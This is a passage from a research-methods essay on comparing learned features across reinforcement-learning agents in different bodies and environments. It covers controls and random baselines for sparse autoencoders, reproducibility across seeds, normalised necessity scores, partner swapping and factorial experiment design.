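A successful transfer does not show that the concepts were matched correctly. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, grouped the activations of three Go-playing agents into 64 concepts each, matched the concepts between agents, and used the matches to transfer one agent's strategy to another. Transfer from a PPO agent to a DQN agent won 69% of games in one comparison. Random matching won 48% on average, but individual attempts ranged from 0% to 96%. Another method won 97% by mapping every concept to the same one, so that the agent always played by one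 fixed rule. The similarity of the matched concepts did not predict success. Transfer from an imitation-trained agent to the DQN agent won 76% of games and the reverse won 39%, although the similarity was the same.

All of these methods run into trouble when the bodies or observations differ:

- **Correlation, CKA and translation maps** need states that both networks can process. A lander's eight numbers mean nothing to a cheetah's network, which expects 17. One could pair states by spare height, but similarity between the networks might then show only that both track the quantity used to pair them.
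- **Retrained probes** need no shared states, but they need a label that means the same thing in both bodies.
- **Matched interventions** need comparable results. More braking in a lander and a harder push from a leg are alike only if the researcher decides that they are. Only the comparison with random directions avoids that decision.

### Controls

Probes need the two baselines in the table: an untrained network and the eight raw inputs. The probe on the raw inputs should be linear, because a flexible one could itself compute spare height from speed and height.

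Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need their own random baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models while holding parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. One of the baselines let directions move some way from their random starting points, so chance doesn't explain all of its success. An SAE feature with a sensible label and some effect on the lander is still weak evidence unless a partly random SAE fails to produce a similar one.

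The researcher should also train several SAEs on each network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs that differed only in seed shared just 30% of their features in one layer of a language model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, though most reappeared in nearly every run or almost none. The stable features carried most of the information necessary for GPT-2's predictions. Together, the unstable features still spanned much the same subspace in each run.

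A "too fast" feature that is missing from the throttle lander's SAE may only have been split up differently. Before concluding that the feature is gone, a researcher should check how often it appears across different SAEs trained on the discrete lander. If it appears in 60% of those, finding it in 55% of the throttle lander's SAEs would not suggest a difference. Testing whether the same subspace still carries the information would also help.

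Training SAEs on more data makes their features more reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million activations. The share of strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, even though the SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the activations nearly as well. The divided lander's flights last roughly 235 steps, so collecting 50 million activations would take more than 200,000 flights. An SAE for a small network with eight inputs may need far fewer activations, but good reconstruction would not show that the SAE had enough.

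The usual threshold for a match, a cosine similarity of 0.7, may also be too low for landers. In a language model with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions almost never have a similarity that high. But a lander's first layer computes weighted sums of eight inputs, so before the nonlinearity its activations vary in at most eight dimensions. In eight dimensions, about 1.8% of random directions have a similarity above 0.7 with any given direction, so a dictionary of 1,024 random directions would contain about 18 matches for any feature by chance. The threshold should therefore be based on random dictionaries in the same space.

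Repeated measurements of the same SAE vary too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reran standard tests five times with different seeds. If the standard deviation over five runs is $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.9s$ for the difference to be reliable. At some settings, two of the tests gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs were trained. A researcher who adapts a benchmark from language models to landers should first check that it scores a trained SAE higher than an untrained one.

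Researchers should compare features only between agents that are about equally good at the task. An agent that lands poorly already crashes for many reasons, so removing a feature may hardly make it worse. Researchers can match agents' scores by choosing among copies saved at different points in training.

The score itself needs a reference point. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, recommends measuring how a random policy does on the same levels. The same reference would improve the necessity score, which can exceed 1 when a lander's score drops below zero. One can use

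$$\frac{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

If a random policy averages $-200$, a lander whose score falls from 250 to $-150$ has lost 400 of the 450 points between its original score and the random policy's, or 89%. Dividing the loss by the original score of 250 would give 160% instead.

Keshari also found that how actions are chosen during testing can reverse a result. In the game Miner, agents that sampled from their action probabilities averaged 5.93 points on new levels, against 1.17 for random play. The same agents averaged 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. A study that samples the discrete lander's actions but uses the mean command for the throttle lander would therefore introduce another difference between them. Reporting results under both rules for both landers would be safest.

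For the divided lander, the researcher should swap partners. Simmons and colleagues paired main-engine agents with side-engine partners they had not trained with. Agents trained with partners that had slow, human-like reactions averaged 203 points with new partners of that kind and 267 with three other kinds. Agents trained with partners saved at different stages of learning averaged 280 points with new partners of that kind and 233 with the other kinds. A partner that lets the craft tilt will also make "too fast" more common, which can change the average effect of removing the feature even if its effect in each situation stays the same. Testing the feature on the same constructed states with every partner separates a change in how often situations occur from a change in the feature's effect within them.

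### Crossing architectures with environments

A useful precedent is *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, in which Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a continuous counterpart of a discrete task. In Banyan, the discrete grid world, an agent carries objects and combines them in the right order to make a goal object. In PointMass, the continuous counterpart, the agent outputs a two-dimensional movement and combines objects at a station. They measured how far the success rate fell when agents moved to a new set of tasks. In Banyan, the drop approached zero as agents trained on more varied tasks. In PointMass, it shrank from about 95 percentage points with one training recipe to about 50 points with 1,000 recipes.

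The benefit of variety therefore carried over, but much of the drop remained. Continuous movement may not be the reason, because PointMass also had different observations, a network without memory, and tasks at most two levels deep instead of six. Seth and colleagues measured success and did not look for features. They also say they varied one component at a time, so combinations might behave differently.

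Combinations matter for the lander too. Suppose that removing the "too fast" feature raises the crash rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

| | Alone | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Network without memory | 40 | 38 |
| Network with memory | 35 | 10 |

A researcher who starts at the top left and changes one thing at a time sees a drop of 2 from adding a partner and of 5 from adding memory, and concludes that neither matters much. The bottom right cell shows that together they matter a great deal, perhaps because memory lets the agent anticipate what its partner will do and rely less on this feature. The interaction is the difference between the two partner effects:

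$$(10 - 35) - (38 - 40) = -23$$

Estimating the interaction as precisely as a difference between two cells takes twice as many seeds per cell. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each cell has $n$ seeds, the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ for the difference and $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 10$, these are 4.5 and 6.3 points, so an interaction of 23 points would be clear, but one of 10 would not.

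A modest version would train networks with and without memory on the four landers, using ten seeds each, for a total of 80 runs. Simmons and colleagues report that each of their runs took 8 to 12 hours on one processor core. Twenty of the runs here would train two partners and take about twice as long. The total would therefore be 800 to 1,200 core-hours, or 25 to 38 hours on a 32-core machine. Swapping partners between seeds needs no further training. Adding the whole and divided versions of the cheetah would bring the total to 120 runs. Pigozzi and Levin trained twice as many for their study of causal emergence.

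Even six environments would show only roughly how much a feature's effect varies between environments. A researcher with less time could start with just the six-action and divided landers, which takes 40 runs. Those runs are enough to estimate how the effects of memory and a partner interact, and the divided lander is the only one of the four in which a lander has another agent to anticipate.
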